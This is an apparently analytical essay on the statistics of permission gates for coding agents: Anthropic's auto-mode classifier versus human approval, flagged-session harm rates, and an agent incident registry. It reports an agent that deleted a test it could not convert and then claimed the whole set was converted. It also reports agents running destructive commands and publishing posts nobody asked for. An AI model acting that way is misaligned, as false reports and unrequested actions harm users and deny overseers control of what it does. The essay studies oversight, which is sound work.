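An ordinary 95% interval for the classifier's miss rate is about 9% to 13%, but it assumes the 1,053 commands are independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. Suppose there were nine, each planted in 117 sessions, and the classifier always allowed one and blocked the others. Its miss rate would be 11.1%, almost exactly the published rate, but the 95% interval for one miss in nine commands is about 0.3% to 48%. The problem is smaller for the human result, because 1,053 different people made those decisions.

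The study can't provide a failure rate in use, since the researchers chose to plant one dangerous command per session. The share of all proposals that are dangerous and run is

(share of proposals that are dangerous) × (miss rate)

If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, 0.0086% of all proposals would be dangerous and get past reviewers like these testers, compared with 0.0011% for the classifier. If one in 100 is dangerous, the figures are 0.86% and 0.11%. Either way, the reviewers let through about eight times as many dangerous actions as the classifier, so the study is much better evidence for comparing the two than for any particular failure rate. Even the ratio might change in real use, where a dangerous command often looks like a reasonable next step in the task.

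Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% therefore depends partly on when the researchers planted the commands, and would have been about 5% if they had always waited for 50 prompts.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click without reading also get through more prompts. If testers worked at different speeds, the late group would contain more careless people even if nobody became less careful. Randomly assigning when each command appears would help only if the comparison included testers who never reached the late prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each command appeared.

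The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer with a live customer database might read a deletion command more carefully than someone paid to work in a temporary copy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Approval rates as evidence of careless review

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one proposed command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of proposals, so a 97% approval rate could even mean that users refuse too much.

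The announcement compares this with the plans that Claude submits for approval, 39% of which users reject. This shows that users read some of what they're asked to approve, but people have many reasons to reject a plan that don't apply to a single command, such as preferring a different design. The planted commands are better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known for each one.

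### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm without an explicit request occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

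Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports this result as manual approval being more than twice as likely to lead to unrequested harmful actions. It mentions that the sessions were flagged, but a reader could easily take the comparison to cover all sessions. Anthropic's sentence is also limited to flagged sessions, but the heading above it, "Auto mode prevents more harmful actions", omits that limit.

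Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions. These shares are made up because the announcement doesn't give the real ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged, with serious unintended harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

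Auto mode now looks slightly worse than manual mode. The order reverses whenever auto sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3/2.4), which might happen because auto sessions run longer and so contain more that could trigger a flag. If auto sessions are flagged less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published figures suggest. The table also assumes that unflagged sessions contain no serious harm, so the result would change again if the safety systems miss more harm in one mode than in the other.

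The number of sessions is also missing. Chance could easily explain the difference if the figures came from 5 of 79 manual sessions and 2 of 83 auto sessions, but not if each group had thousands of sessions. Anthropic adds that the gap appeared at every severity level it tested, but those comparisons share many sessions, so they are weaker evidence than separate samples would be.

### Who used which mode

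Users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first release to 24 March, as a preview for one subscription plan, and the general release to 10 July. In May and June, a user or an administrator therefore still had to choose auto mode. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and auto mode for long tasks. If people were already dividing their work this way, there were more opportunities for serious damage in manual sessions.

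A difference in the mix of work could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 30% of the flagged manual sessions and 10% of the flagged auto sessions involved production systems. Suppose also that serious harm occurred in 20% of these sessions and 0.4% of the others, whichever gate was in place. The rates would be

manual: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.4% = 6.3%

auto: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 2.4%

which are the published figures, from two gates that work equally well. An analyst with access to the sessions could check this by comparing production work with production work. New data won't necessarily be easier to interpret. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, so people who use manual approval there are now the ones who had to choose it.

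There is still good evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. The flagged sessions and the planted commands both support it, and self-selection can't explain the planted-command result, because both gates received the same commands. The classifier caught them at more than six times the testers' rate. Auto sessions are probably also longer, so counting harm per action instead of per session should make auto mode look better.

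Many users weren't reviewing commands carefully before auto mode. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and in June 2026 about 48% of active command-line users had rules that approve practically any command in advance. Auto mode doesn't apply those rules, so for those users, switching to it adds a check on commands that used to run without one.

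It is much less clear that an operator with careful reviewers should switch. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A reviewer who knows that the shop's payments run on a shared server has information that a classifier may lack. The shop can measure its own reviewers by planting dangerous commands in the prompts they review, with execution disabled. If they catch 60 of 100, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 70%, far above the testers' 13.6% but below the classifier's 89%. The shop would have to run the classifier on the same 100 commands before choosing between it and the reviewers.

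### The same behaviour in different collections

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions in tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. They attributed the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Both figures can be right. If tasks like these accounted for 5% of the dangerous actions in ordinary use, and the rest resembled the 52 behind Anthropic's figure, the overall miss rate would be about 20%. If they accounted for half, it would be 49%. An operator would need to know which kind of task its own agent faces more often.

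Having a proper denominator doesn't remove this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions and reported rates over all judged sessions, including those with no sign of trouble. One behaviour was overselling, which means making work sound more complete or certain than it is. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then claimed to have converted the set. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, but in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the organisation that did the study.

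Combining the two would give about 1.1%, but that rate describes neither group of users and depends on how many sessions the study included from each. The study doesn't isolate the reason for the difference. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The shop would do better to consider which collection its own work resembles than to use the average.

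### Incident registries without a denominator

Incident registries start from failures that became public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong, and records how much autonomy the agent exercised in each event.

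| Autonomy | Records | Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations | Records with real harm | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 76 | 7 | 8% |
| Actions need approval | 25 | 23 | 2 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 117 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 26 | 32 | 54% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of published records, so the increase from 8% with approval to 54% without it does not show that removing approval raises the risk of harm. Nobody knows how many sessions of each kind took place. Suppose there were 1 million sessions with approval and 100 million fully autonomous ones. The table would then imply 2 harmful events per million sessions with approval and 0.32 per million without it. With the session numbers swapped, the rates would be 0.02 and 32 per million, a far larger difference than the table suggests.

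The pattern in the last column comes largely from how the events became public. Vulnerability reports and demonstrations rarely involve real harm (3 of the 242 here). They make up 23 of the 25 records with approval but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Harm occurred in 30 of the 33 other fully autonomous records and in both of the other records with approval, but two records are far too few to show whether approval helps.

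Which incidents get published also depends on who looks for them. One research site is the largest source, and removing the ten largest sources raises the overall share of entries with real harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues note that successful controls seldom get reported, so a command that a reviewer stopped in time will usually be missing from the registry, just as its outcome is missing from the operator's log. They say their data can't establish failure rates or show how well controls work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

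The records are more useful for deciding what to test. In the full registry, 92 records describe failures that no attacker triggered, including destructive shell commands and posts nobody had asked the agent to publish. Of those 92 failures, 87 caused real harm. If the shop's agent can publish anything, the shop should count unwanted publication as a failure.
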